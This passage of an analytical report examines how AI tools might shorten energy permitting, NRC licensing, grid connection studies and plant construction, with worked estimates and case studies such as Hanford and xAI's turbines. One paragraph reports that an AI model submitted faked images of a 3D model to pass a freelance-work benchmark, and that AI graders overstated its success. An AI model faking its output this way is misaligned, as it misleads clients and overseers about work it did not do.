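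The trial covered only one chapter, and Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports further limits. The expert who reviewed the text judged it to be of "Revision 0", or first-draft, quality. The team used only publicly available documents, whereas a real application would include trade secrets and need a secure system. The one-day figure covers only generating the document, after specialists had written instructions for each step of the drafting. The October rule on demonstration data makes this kind of conversion more useful, because more applicants will have approved material to convert.

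The start-up Aalo Atomics reports a larger effect from Microsoft's generative AI tools, which cut its permitting workload by 92% and saved an estimated $80 million a year, according to Nucleation Capital's *NRC expedites Part 70 license application from Radiant Nuclear* (2026). At $250 an hour, the labour rate that Dave and colleagues use, $80 million would pay for 320,000 hours, or about 160 people working full time. That is a lot of permitting staff for a start-up, so the estimate probably compares Aalo's costs with those of a hypothetical company doing everything by hand. Aalo's first test reactor went through the Energy Department's approval process instead of NRC licensing.

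Neither result measures how much sooner a developer gets a permit. Suppose engineers spend 12 months on design and analysis, then 6 months writing the application, and the NRC takes 18 months to review it. If AI cuts the writing time by 92%, the total falls from 36 months to 30.5, a saving of 15%. In practice, writers start while engineers are still calculating. If only the last month of writing comes after the final calculation, the total is 31 months, and the same tool saves 0.9 months, or 3%. Everstar's four to six weeks would shrink in the same way, because teams write the chapters of an application in parallel.

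Writing an application faster also does not by itself shorten the work behind it. Someone still has to test the fuel, drill boreholes at the site and run the accident simulations. Managers still have to approve the application, since their company is responsible for what it tells the regulator.

AI could save more time by making applications complete than by drafting them faster. At 60 to 90 days a round, three questions that each depend on the previous answer take six to nine months. A tool that spotted the missing analysis before the developer applied could save all of that time, if the review was waiting for the answers. The Department of Energy says that Gordian identified missing and incomplete information in its source documents. The importance of a complete application also fits X-energy's explanation of why the Long Mott review went quickly.

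The Department of Energy also cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center, which found that AI could cut both document preparation and review cycles by as much as 50%. No completed licence has yet confirmed this estimate.

### AI agents on both sides of the review

Dave and colleagues at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories propose a shared protocol that would let the applicant's and the regulator's AI agents question each other directly. Each message would have a fixed type and a confidentiality label and would go into a permanent log. A human official would have to sign any step with legal force, such as a formal request for additional information.

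The researchers carried out two pieces of work and projected the rest. In one, a language model sorted 1,236 NRC documents on advanced reactors by subject, type and obstacles to progress. Responses to requests for additional information made up 69% of them. In 95% of the documents, the model found no outside obstacle, such as missing data from a supplier. The researchers infer that agents could handle much of this correspondence. But the sample contains only responses that applicants managed to finish, so it may understate how often answers are held up.

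The other test was a mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium test loop at Argonne. The same team built both the regulator's agent and the applicant's agent. The regulator's agent asked about the software's false alarm rate and how quickly it would detect a fault, and the applicant's agent answered both rounds of questions in under two minutes. In another exchange, the regulator's agent asked for proof that the software worked. The answers showed that the test reports were incomplete and that nobody had independently checked them. The agent then drafted a formal request and stopped for a human to approve it.

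All of the months and dollars are projections for a full design certification with 4,000 questions.

| Case | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed baseline without AI | 42 months | $89 million |
| Each side uses its own agents | 21 months | $54–74 million |
| Agents use a shared protocol | 15 months | $21–44 million |

The baseline cost is for 4,000 questions at an average of 89 hours each and $250 an hour. To project the savings, the researchers assumed a share of labour that AI would replace. In their middle scenario, that share is 72% for complex engineering questions with the shared protocol and 40% without it. They based these rates on studies of consultants, programmers and other office workers. If the higher rates applied both with and without the protocol, the gap between the two cases in that scenario would be about $15 million instead of $36 million.

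The demonstration also tested the cheapest kind of exchange. In the cost model, routine and standard questions make up 36% of all questions but less than 4% of the cost. Complex questions account for 80% of the projected savings, and many of them require new engineering analysis, but the mock review ended before anyone had to do that analysis.

The timeline depends on the hardest questions, which involve methods that the NRC hasn't seen before. In simplified notation, the formula is

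T = [(a + q + r) + D × (a + h + r)] / 30 + 6

T is the total time in months. The first bracket covers questions that the two sides can handle in parallel, and the second covers chains in which each question depends on the last answer. The physics calculations for one round take a = 15 days. Human experts need q = 84 days to work through 252 independent drafts at three a day, and h = 7 days to review a single draft. D is the number of rounds in a chain, set at 6. r is the time to pass a question between the organisations. The last term adds six months of preparatory talks.

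With the shared protocol, r is 5 days. The bracketed terms then add up to 104 + 162 = 266 days, or about 9 months, and the total is 15 months. If each side has its own agents but people still pass the questions back and forth, r is 30 days and the total is 21 months.

AI's drafting speed has no effect on either total, because an agent drafts the hardest answers in 6 hours while the physics calculations run for 15 days. The schedule does depend on the number of human experts. If they could review only half as many drafts a day, the formula would give almost 20 months with the shared protocol, because complex questions would then have the longest queue. The loss of experienced NRC staff therefore matters even if the agents work perfectly.

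The comparison with 42 months probably exaggerates the benefit. The researchers apply their formula only to the two cases with AI and take the baseline from past reviews, which include design changes and other delays that the formula omits. They say a round takes 60 to 90 days today. If those figures cover the whole round, the formula gives 24 to 30 months without AI. Compared with that estimate, separate agents would save 3 to 9 months and the shared protocol would save 9 to 15 months.

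The NRC's recent review of Long Mott took 18 months. Excluding six months of talks before the application, the modelled review takes 15 months with separate agents and 9 with the shared protocol. AI would therefore save 3 to 9 months compared with the agency's current pace, and perhaps less, since a construction permit requires less detail than certifying a full design. X-energy also spent about seven years in talks before it applied, compared with six months in the model. The researchers expect institutional barriers to be the main obstacle, because the NRC would have to accept exchanges between machines as part of its official record.

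### Environmental review

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a project before they approve or fund it. The law applies to reactors, interstate gas pipelines and solar farms on federal land, but many gas and solar plants on private land need only state and local permits. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, with a median of 3.5. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years for an impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. By 2024 the median for impact statements was about 2.2 years. As at the NRC, much of the improvement came before agencies made wide use of AI.

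Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs PermitAI, the main federal research project on AI for environmental reviews. Its staff have collected more than 100,000 documents from past reviews and are building tools that search them, sort public comments and help draft new text. For example, an analyst studying a transmission line's effect on an eagle population could see how other agencies handled the same question.

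In *RAG vs. Long Context* (2024), Phan and colleagues at the laboratory also tested several language models on questions about impact statements. The models answered more accurately when software first found the relevant passages than when they received the whole document. They did better on yes-or-no questions than on open-ended ones. Current models are much stronger, but the test measured reading comprehension, which is only part of an environmental review.

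DraftNEPABench, a benchmark the laboratory published with OpenAI in 2026, comes closer to the real work because it tests AI agents on drafting sections of these documents. The two organisations estimated that agents could reduce drafting time by up to 15%. If drafting took half of a 2.2-year review, that would save up to two months. Biologists would still have to survey plants and animals in the right season, and the public would still need time to comment.

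Lawsuits can add years after the agency has finished its review. Bennon and Wilson, at Stanford, found in 2023 that 28% of the large energy and transport projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018 had faced lawsuits, as had nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, studied appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022 and found that cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency's approval. The agencies won about 80% of them. Construction can sometimes continue during a lawsuit, but lenders may refuse to finance a plant whose permit a court could cancel.

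AI could make approvals easier to defend by checking that the agency has answered every public comment and considered the obvious alternatives. Opponents can use the same tools to find weaknesses and write objections, so challenges could increase. The Supreme Court probably did more to reduce the legal risk in May 2025, when it told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail a review needs.

### Grid connection studies

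Grid operators usually study connection requests in batches. Engineers add the proposed plants to a computer model of the network, simulate the failure of each major line or transformer, and look for equipment that would overload. They then design upgrades and divide the cost among the developers. Some developers withdraw when they see their share, so the engineers have to recalculate the upgrades for those who remain.

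Software has produced its most impressive speed-up in grid studies. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the Midwest, used a program called SUGAR to repeat the first phase of an earlier study. The original took 686 days, and the repeat took 10. SUGAR is faster largely because it uses better mathematical methods to solve network equations and automates model building, so the result is weak evidence of what language models can do. The 686 days also probably included time spent collecting data and correcting errors, which MISO didn't have to repeat.

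The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator to MISO's west, announced a project with Hitachi Energy in 2025 that aims to cut study analysis time by 80%. That year, PJM began working with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, on tools to check applications and combine the many separate models of its network. Neither announcement included a measured reduction in the time it takes to get connected.

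Even if a grid study is finished faster, utilities still need land, permits, crews and scarce transformers to build the upgrades it recommends. PJM said in 2025 that projects totalling about 46 gigawatts had completed its process but had not been built.

Suppose a solar developer waits 36 months for a connection agreement and another 24 for the utility to build the upgrades, 60 months in total. Calculations take 12 of the first 36 months, and the rest goes on correcting data, negotiating and waiting for other developers to decide. If AI cuts the calculation time by 80%, the developer saves 9.6 months, or 16% of the total. If AI instead finds a nearby connection point that needs no upgrades, and the solar farm takes 12 months to build, the total falls to 48 months even if the study is no faster. With both improvements, it falls to 38.4 months.

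Fast software makes that kind of search practical. If a study takes days, a developer can test dozens of sites and plant sizes before applying, and the operator can compare several upgrades for the same problem. Developers who can estimate their costs in advance are also less likely to withdraw and force the operator to redo everyone else's study. But good connection points are limited, and developers with the same software would compete for them.

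### Whether fluent documents can hide missing analysis

Critics worry that AI will produce convincing documents that lack sound engineering. Reviewers can treat bad writing in an application as a sign that the engineering may also be weak, and AI removes that sign. According to FedScoop, senators at the May 2026 budget hearing questioned the risks of faster reviews at an agency that is losing staff, particularly the use of data from Energy Department and military reactors.

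This kind of mistake appeared in the Everstar trial, where, according to Nuclear News, the tool had trouble distinguishing a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose a reactor normally runs with coolant between 280 and 320 °C, and its fuel could be damaged above 350 °C. A document that gives 350 °C as the top of the normal range would look plausible because the number comes from a real source, but operators who followed it could run the reactor with no safety margin.

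Developers of these tools reply that every statement should be traceable. Gordian retrieves passages from approved documents and cites them in its text. Dave and colleagues would require each technical claim to trace to a regulation, a controlled engineering document or an earlier signed record, and would send any claim without such support to a human author. They add that a permanent log doesn't make its contents true, and that a hallucination, once signed, stays in it.

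Traceability works well for catching invented facts. It is less effective at catching a correct number in the wrong place, like the coolant limit, and it can't reveal a missing analysis, because there is no statement to trace. To find omissions, someone has to compare the application with a list of what it should contain. AI can help with this. In the mock review, the regulator's agent found that the application claimed to follow a software standard but gave no evidence of testing. The Department of Energy plans a separate reviewing agent to check AI-written documents against NRC guidance. But the drafting and reviewing agents may overlook the same things if they use the same underlying model.

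The other safeguard is human review, which depends on experts having enough time. A tool that cuts six weeks of writing to a day can leave reviewers with far more text and no more time to read it. Engineers who write a chapter by hand also notice problems as they work, and some of that checking disappears when they only read a finished draft. An agency could measure the loss by planting known errors and omissions in AI-written applications and counting how many its reviewers find. Neither the Everstar trial nor the mock review included such a test. It would cost little compared with a reactor licence and would help the NRC decide how much reviewing time it can safely save.

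## Trials of AI and robots in design, scheduling and site work

After a plant gets its permits, engineers still have to finish the design and crews have to build it. Laboratories and companies have begun testing AI in both design and construction, and robots in some of the construction work. Most of the gains they report come from simulations, single tasks or a manufacturer's own measurements.

### The Prometheus target

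The most explicit official target is in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, which calls for AI to at least double the speed of nuclear deployment and cut operating costs by more than half. The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to apply AI to science and engineering. Idaho National Laboratory leads its reactor project, Prometheus.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) puts the federal award at $60 million over three years, if Congress provides the money. The Department of Energy had advertised awards of this type at $6 million to $15 million, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*. Companies have also promised more than $200 million. That sum includes computers, software, data and other in-kind support, and just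 over $30 million of it is cash for research at laboratories and universities, according to the project's website, Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*.

The Prometheus project's 32 partners include Westinghouse, GE Vernova, Nvidia and the builder Kiewit Nuclear Solutions, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that X-energy has committed $10 million and offered its reactor and fuel designs as the project's main technical platform.

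The plan relies on AI agents that share information across a project. Argonne National Laboratory describes engineering agents that pass design changes between disciplines, licensing agents that compare a new design with past regulatory decisions, and monitoring agents that track factories and building sites. If these agents worked, they would address several of the information failures at Vogtle. The laboratories aim to have a production version of the platform running by March 2027.

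Argonne also lists four results so far. The team created the first digital twin of an operating reactor, showed that AI could control a simulated small reactor, cut an engineering analysis from days to hours, and used AI to design hardware that operators installed in a test reactor. The digital twin may be older than the programme. Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University were running one for a university training reactor by mid-2023, and Power Magazine reports that the laboratory called it an industry first. In a separate demonstration, Idaho National Laboratory staff in Idaho Falls adjusted the power of a research reactor at Purdue University. Remote operation could eventually reduce operating costs, but it wouldn't speed up construction. Of Argonne's four results, only the faster analysis directly concerns the schedule, and Argonne doesn't explain how much of a project consists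 of such analyses.

The target has also become more detailed. The Department of Energy now wants design and licensing to go ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster, to help the industry halve deployment times. Whether these gains would be enough depends on how much of a project is spent waiting for parts. Tenfold faster preparation would shorten the ten-year reactor project described earlier to 6.4 years. To reach five years, faster manufacturing would have to save another 1.4, which is possible only if the project spends about 2.1 of its six construction years waiting for factories to make parts. A long order queue would reduce that saving.

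It is also unclear which construction time the department wants to halve. Half of the roughly 130 months that Vogtle took is 65 months, and Chinese builders already aim for about 56 with a similar reactor. Half of the 80 to 96 months that Shirvan projects for the next US plant is 40 to 48 months, which would be a much greater achievement. The Idaho laboratory has promised to record a baseline before it applies AI to any workflow and to publish the data at each major milestone. The data will show whether particular tasks got faster, but a baseline for the whole project would also have to cover the waiting between tasks.

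The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the Genesis Mission, criticises it for spreading its effort over 26 challenges, many without a measurable outcome. The institute cites the nuclear target as a good example of an explicit goal. The Department of Energy has since widened the programme to 33 challenges, according to Nuclear News, and 297 projects, according to its announcement *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

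### Fast models in place of slow physics

Reactor designers depend on simulations that can take hours or days. One program, for example, may follow millions of simulated particles one at a time to work out how neutrons behave in a core. Other programs calculate temperatures, coolant flow and stresses in the metal. Each result affects the others, so engineers have to repeat all the calculations when they change the design.

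A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a full simulation. Engineers run the full simulation for a few hundred designs, varying features such as the fuel's enrichment and the spacing between rods. They train a neural network to predict the results and test it on designs left out of the training. Then they use the network to search thousands of other designs and run the full simulation on the most promising ones.

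If a full simulation takes six hours, simulating 2,000 designs would take 12,000 computer hours. Using 200 simulations to train the surrogate and 20 to check the best designs would take 1,320 hours, about one-ninth as many. A faster neural network would barely reduce the total, because the 220 full simulations account for nearly all of it.

A large speed-up in a single calculation is weak evidence that a whole project will go faster. The Department of Energy reports that MALA, a surrogate model from Sandia National Laboratories and a German partner, predicts the electronic structure of a material with 2,000 atoms more than 5,000 times faster than the standard method. A designer could use such a tool to choose a better alloy for testing, but technicians would still have to irradiate samples to find out how the alloy ages.

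Surrogates also tend to fail outside the range of their training data. This is a particular problem for safety analysis, which depends on extremes such as the hottest fuel rod in the worst accident. A model with an average error of 1% can be wrong by far more in that case. Engineers can limit the risk by using surrogates to choose a design and full simulations to prove it safe. They can also avoid the surrogates' approximation by running full simulations on faster chips. Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia are adapting several full reactor simulation programs to do this, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026).

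The licensing model by Dave and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much time faster physics calculations could save. In that model, a 15-day round of physics calculations occurs seven times in sequence. If each round took one day instead, the projected time with the shared AI protocol would fall from 15 months to a little under 12. Preparatory talks and human review would take up most of the remaining time.

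### Language models at Oak Ridge

*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day trial in May 2025 in which 14 teams at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on research problems in fission and fusion. The models were good at summarising literature, finding gaps in it and planning work. One team used them to plan a programme of corrosion experiments for two types of advanced reactor, including a budget of $12.2 million. Another used ChatGPT to develop models that estimate damage in a material from sound and strain measurements. These models explained at least 90% of the variation, but the data were synthetic.

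The test closest to plant engineering concerned a power uprate, an increase in an existing reactor's output. The team wanted to link simulations of the neutrons, the coolant, the fuel and the steel vessel. ChatGPT suggested suitable programs and worked out what data each should pass to the next. But the input files it wrote to describe the reactor to two of the main programs were far from usable, even after the team supplied manuals and simple examples. None of the 14 teams ended the day with production-ready code.

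Current models are much better programmers, so these failures are poor evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. But US export controls, one cause of the failures, still restrict many reactor programs and leave few public examples for a model to learn from. Companies can solve this by running models on their own secure systems, as Westinghouse does, and Prometheus will let partners install its platform behind their own firewalls.

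The uprate team proposed another remedy, software that checks each input file and returns any errors to the model so that it can try again. Coding agents already work this way. The checks should lead to files that run, but someone still has to compare each file with the actual design, because a file that runs can describe the wrong reactor, for instance if it uses a pipe diameter from an outdated drawing.

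### How often AI finishes professional work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. Its 240 projects come mostly from experienced freelancers who had already done them for clients. Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

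In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The next-best models in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

Few of the projects resemble the design of a power plant. The projects include computer-aided design and architecture, along with animation, music, graphic design and video games. The final set contains nothing from the freelance platform's categories for civil, electrical, mechanical or chemical engineering. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded project management and work that requires a team or conversations with the client. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours. NuScale's first design application took 2 million labour hours, about 69,000 times as many, and much of that effort went into keeping thousands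 of documents consistent.

Even so, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% could matter a great deal for engineering offices. Suppose an engineer checks every piece of AI work and redoes the rejected ones from scratch. The human effort, as a share of doing everything by hand, is

H = c + (1 − p)

Here c is the effort of checking a piece of work as a fraction of the effort of producing it, and p is the share of pieces that pass. If c is 0.1, a pass rate of 2.5% gives an H of 1.08, so using AI makes the work slower. A pass rate of 41.3% gives an H of 0.69, a saving of 31%. At that higher pass rate, the saving disappears if checking takes more than 41% of the effort of doing the work, which is plausible for a safety calculation that the checker has to repeat independently.

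Checking AI's work can be hard for other reasons. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model in one project, which evaluators could detect only by opening the model itself. The AI evaluators that the index's developers tried overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. A construction manager who relied on AI to inspect AI-drawn pipework could face the same problem.

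Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on ordinary office tasks taken from the real work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. But if scores keep rising at the past year's pace, the limits of late 2026 won't apply for long to a plant just entering design.

### Westinghouse and Google's scheduling tool

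In November 2025, Westinghouse and Google demonstrated an AI tool for planning the construction of AP1000 reactors. They had developed it together in about six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?* (2025), planners normally spend months dividing a reactor's design into hundreds of thousands of construction tasks, such as fitting pipes, erecting steel and welding joints. The tool creates these tasks directly from the plant's 3D model.

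It then estimates how long the tasks will take, simulating disruptions such as late deliveries, sickness and a shortage of nuclear electricians. Before crews arrive each day, it identifies which tasks can't go ahead and why. An optimisation program tries other sequences and looks for the tasks that, if done that day, would most reduce the project's final cost and duration. A person reviews and approves the new schedule.

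The demonstration covered one room with 345 tasks, which the tool estimated would take about 160 days. After ten rounds of optimisation, the estimated cost fell 26%, from $3.8 million to about $2.8 million. Nuclear News gives no figure for the days saved. Google's *How Westinghouse is reenergizing nuclear power with — and for — AI* mentions significant time and cost savings in early pilots, also without figures.

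A planner who knew about each obstacle before the shift could have prevented much of the waiting at older US reactor sites, so the tool addresses a real problem. But both cost estimates for the room come from a simulation, and the saving depends on what the simulated crews do without the tool. Real foremen already rearrange work when a delivery is late. If the simulated ones stick to the original plan and stand idle, the estimated saving is too large because it includes the benefit of decisions that people would have made anyway.

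Choosing the best of several estimates also exaggerates savings. If ten schedules would all cost the same, and the simulation's estimates have random errors of about 5%, the lowest estimate will on average be nearly 8% below the true cost. The optimiser in the demonstration may have found a real saving, but only a comparison with finished work could show how large it was.

Rooms also share workers, so a schedule that sends electricians to one room when they are needed may take them away from another, as happened between the two units at Vogtle. To avoid this, an optimiser would have to plan the whole site at once, with hundreds of times as many tasks as in the demonstration and reliable information about all of them.

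A plant can't start until every essential room is ready. If 20 rooms each have a 90% chance of being finished on time, the chance that all 20 are on time is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Making one room certain to finish on time raises this to only 14%. If the tool raised every room to 98%, the chance would be 67%. AI scheduling could therefore be worth much more across a whole plant than the results from one room suggest, provided it works almost everywhere. This calculation treats delays in different rooms as independent, but a missing drawing or a shortage of electricians can delay many rooms at once.

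### Evidence on other planning tools

Other companies have sold AI scheduling software for years, but independent measurements of its effect are hard to find. ALICE Technologies, whose software generates and compares large numbers of possible construction schedules, advertises an average 17% reduction in project duration. This figure is weak evidence of the effect on site unless the company compares finished projects that used the software with similar ones that didn't.

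The British company nPlan trains models on hundreds of thousands of past schedules to predict which tasks will run late. Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railways, tried this on data from its Great Western main line project and estimated in 2020 that earlier warnings could have saved up to £30 million. Using past data makes it possible to check the predictions against what happened. But managers would have had to act on the warnings to save that money, and Vogtle's managers failed to act on warnings about the cable separation problem.

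There is more field evidence for planning methods that don't use AI. In advanced work packaging, planners release a job to a crew only when the drawings, materials and access are all ready. The Construction Industry Institute at the University of Texas has reported case studies in which productivity rose by around 25% and total costs fell by about 10%. The companies chose to adopt the method, and they may already have been better managed than others. Still, AI could do much of the checking that the method requires, and 25% is a reasonable first guess at the productivity gain it might achieve on a poorly organised site.

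Most controlled experiments concern instructions for individual workers. A 2015 study by Hou, Wang and Truijens compared people assembling pipework from ordinary drawings with people who saw each step in augmented reality, which overlays a digital image on the real workpiece. The augmented reality group took about half the time and made about half as many errors. That effect is large for a small laboratory task, but far below the tenfold increase in physical output that some growth theorists think AI direction could bring. Crews on a real site would also lose time to missing parts and inspections, which better instructions don't remove.

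### Robots on solar farms

Robots have made the most progress on solar farms, where the ground is open and the same few movements repeat many thousands of times. The power company AES has developed Maximo, a vehicle with an arm that lifts panels onto their supports. AES reports that four of the vehicles installed 100 megawatts of panels at its Bellefield project in California, with the latest version placing more than one panel a minute. Crews working with the robots installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, almost twice the rate of manual crews under similar conditions.

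The Chinese company Leapting reports a similar speed, about 60 panels an hour, for a robot that mounted almost 10,000 panels at a solar farm in Australia. The US company Built Robotics advertises an autonomous machine for driving the steel piles that hold up the panels, and says it can drive up to 300 a day with a crew of two. These are the companies' own figures, and "up to" usually describes a good day. Averages over a whole project would be more useful because they would include time lost to mud, wind, breakdowns and moves between rows.

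A 100-megawatt solar plant needs about 167,000 panels of 600 watts each. Four robots that each place one panel a minute for eight hours a day would install them in 87 working days, or about four months. Four people working by hand at half that speed would take about eight months. If panel installation were on the critical path throughout, the robots would shorten a 24-month project by four months, or 17%.

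The real saving is probably smaller. A contractor can already finish sooner by hiring a second crew, so robots mainly save time where workers are scarce. Panel installation also overlaps with other work, because crews mount panels on finished rows while others drive piles further along. At a site that has to wait for its transformer or grid connection, installing the panels faster would not bring the plant online sooner.

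### Welding, layout and earth-moving

Welding robots work well in pipe workshops. A machine rotates the pipe while the torch stays above it, so the robot always welds in the easiest position. Novarc, which makes such robots, advertises three to five times the output of a manual welder. In a finished building the pipe can't turn, so the torch has to travel around it, often with little room between the pipe and a wall. Contractors can clamp a track around the joint and have a small machine carry the torch along it, but people still have to align the pipe ends, set up the machine and inspect the result. If the torch burns for a quarter of a welder's shift, doubling the welding speed shortens the job by an eighth.

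The largest reduction in welding time came from a different physical process, electron-beam welding. In 2024, the British steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters used it to complete four thick welds on a full-size demonstration vessel for a small reactor in less than 24 hours. The company said conventional welding would have taken about a year. AI could help control such a process or look for others like it, but manufacturers need code and regulatory acceptance of the welds before they can use the method for a working reactor.

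Layout robots drive across a bare floor and print the positions of walls, pipe supports and anchors from the digital plans. HP advertises that its machine works up to ten times faster than people with tape measures and chalk lines. Layout takes up little of a project's time, so accuracy matters more than speed. An anchor in the wrong place can cause days of rework, and a robot that printed cable routes on the floor at the required distance apart might have prevented some of the violations at Vogtle.

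In *Science Robotics* in 2021, Zhang and colleagues at Baidu and the University of Maryland reported a field test in which their autonomous excavator loaded material for more than 24 hours without human help. Its hourly rate was about that of an experienced operator, so the gain came from working through the night. In Japan, the contractor Kajima has used a fleet of autonomous bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks to build the Naruse dam, with a few people supervising from a control room.

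Suppose a gas plant's site needs three months of excavation and levelling in ten-hour days. Machines working around the clock at the same rate would finish in five weeks, saving almost two months. In the worked example, the plant would open that much earlier if the turbine lead time were 12 months, but no earlier if it were 48 months.

### Work that people still do by hand

Most of the difficult work in building a gas plant or reactor comes after the earth-moving and structural work, in crowded rooms where every task is slightly different. The table outlines current practice.

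| Task | Machines in use | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Robots lift and place panels | Supply panels, connect cables, replace damaged parts |
| Earth-moving | Autonomous excavators, bulldozers and rollers on some sites | Work around buried pipes and existing structures |
| Pipework | Workshop robots, track-mounted welders | Fit, align and support pipes on site, inspect joints |
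| Electrical work | Powered cable pullers | Route, connect, label and test cables |
| Turbines and large vessels | Cranes and hydraulic jacks | Rig loads, align shafts, tighten and check bolts |
| Scaffolding and insulation | Mainly hand-held tools | Almost everything |

Electrical work matters most for the schedule because it comes late and many systems can't start without it. It is also difficult for robots. Cables are heavy and flexible and have to pass through trays and wall openings in a set order, and an electrician may have to strip and connect dozens of thin wires at each end. No construction robot on the market could have done the cable repairs at Vogtle.

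Better AI may reduce this gap faster than the history of construction robots suggests. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test of robot control, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. But simulations leave out much of what makes building sites hard for robots, such as dust, worn connectors and parts that don't quite match the drawings.

### Trials that are still missing

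The cheapest useful trial would test a scheduling tool on a completed project. Researchers could give the tool the information that Vogtle's managers had each week, without the later outcomes, and compare its forecasts and suggested sequences with what happened. This would show whether the tool flagged problems early enough for managers to act, though it couldn't prove that its schedule would have worked. Georgia Power and its contractors would have to release detailed records that are now mostly private.

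Solar farms are the best place for a controlled trial on site, because they consist of many nearly identical blocks. A contractor could assign robots to half of the blocks at random and manual crews to the rest, then record each block's labour hours, defects and days until it was ready for testing. A trial of scheduling tools would have to randomise whole sites, because crews move between blocks. AI-assisted design needs a longer trial that counts errors found during construction as well as hours saved in the office.

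None of these would replace a comparison of completed plants, from the decision to build until commercial operation. The number of plants required depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

In this formula, n is the number of plants in each group, σ is the normal variation in their schedules and δ is the difference that AI makes. If schedules typically vary by 20%, detecting a 10% reduction takes about 64 plants with AI and 64 without. That is feasible for solar farms but not for reactors. Detecting the 50% reduction that Prometheus promises would take about three plants in each group, or a few more to be safe, since the rule is less accurate for small numbers.

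Google says Westinghouse plans to have ten AP1000s under construction in the United States by 2030. If Westinghouse introduced the scheduling tool at different stages in different units, researchers could compare the same kind of work with and without it. If all ten units use the tool from the start, its effect will be hard to separate from the benefits of a finished design and more experienced crews.

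## Case studies of plants built unusually fast

A few projects have gone from an empty site to a working reactor or power station in less than a year, with little or no help from AI. They are evidence of which limits on construction speed a builder can overcome with money, urgency or looser rules, and of what the builder gives up in return.

### Hanford's B Reactor

The chemical company DuPont built the world's first large nuclear reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, to make plutonium for the US atomic bomb. Work on the reactor building started in October 1943, after several months of site preparation. Operators started the chain reaction on 26 September 1944, about eleven and a half months later. The reactor was designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat, about one-fourteenth as much as an AP1000.

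B Reactor generated no electricity, because it had no steam system, turbine or generator. Pumps drove water from the Columbia River through aluminium tubes in a block of graphite, and the heated water went back to the river. DuPont therefore needed neither a forged pressure vessel nor the thick steam pipes that require a lot of welding at a power plant. The reactor also lacked the containment building that modern rules require.

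The government gave Hanford wartime priority for materials and evicted about 1,500 people from the land. The workforce peaked at about 45,000 in mid-1944, roughly five times the peak at Vogtle, although these workers were also building two more reactors and the plants that separated the plutonium. By the end of 1945, Hanford had cost about $390 million, a fifth of the cost of the bomb programme. The scientists in Chicago who had conceived the reactor checked DuPont's drawings, but the United States had no nuclear regulator yet.

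At Hanford, DuPont started building before the design was complete and before the pilot reactor in Tennessee had run. The same practice at Vogtle led to years of rework and licence amendments. Hanford's engineers could change a drawing without asking a regulator. They also had spare capacity, because DuPont built 2,004 fuel channels when the physicists' design needed about 1,500.

Soon after start-up, the reactor's power fell to zero on its own because the chain reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Operators overcame the loss by loading fuel into the spare channels, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. A modern simulation would easily predict the effect. In 1944, though, nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, so an AI system with every document then in existence would have lacked that measurement.

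Hanford's chemical plants released radioactive iodine into the air in their first years, and some of the waste tanks have leaked. The cleanup began in 1989, and the government expects it to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the waste comes from four decades of plutonium production, so building one reactor quickly accounts for little of that cost.

### Gas turbines at xAI's data centres

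The AI company xAI has installed gas power much faster than utilities do. When it opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the local grid could not yet supply all the power it wanted, so it brought in turbines on trailers. Aerial photographs taken for an environmental group in spring 2025 showed about 35 of them. That July, the county health department issued a permit for 15.

For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the civil rights organisation NAACP alleges that the company installed and ran 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without air permits. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July 2026 that regulators' emails gave a later count of 59 unpermitted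 turbines. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Satellite Explorer* that by June 2026 the site could generate enough electricity for about 900 megawatts of computing equipment.

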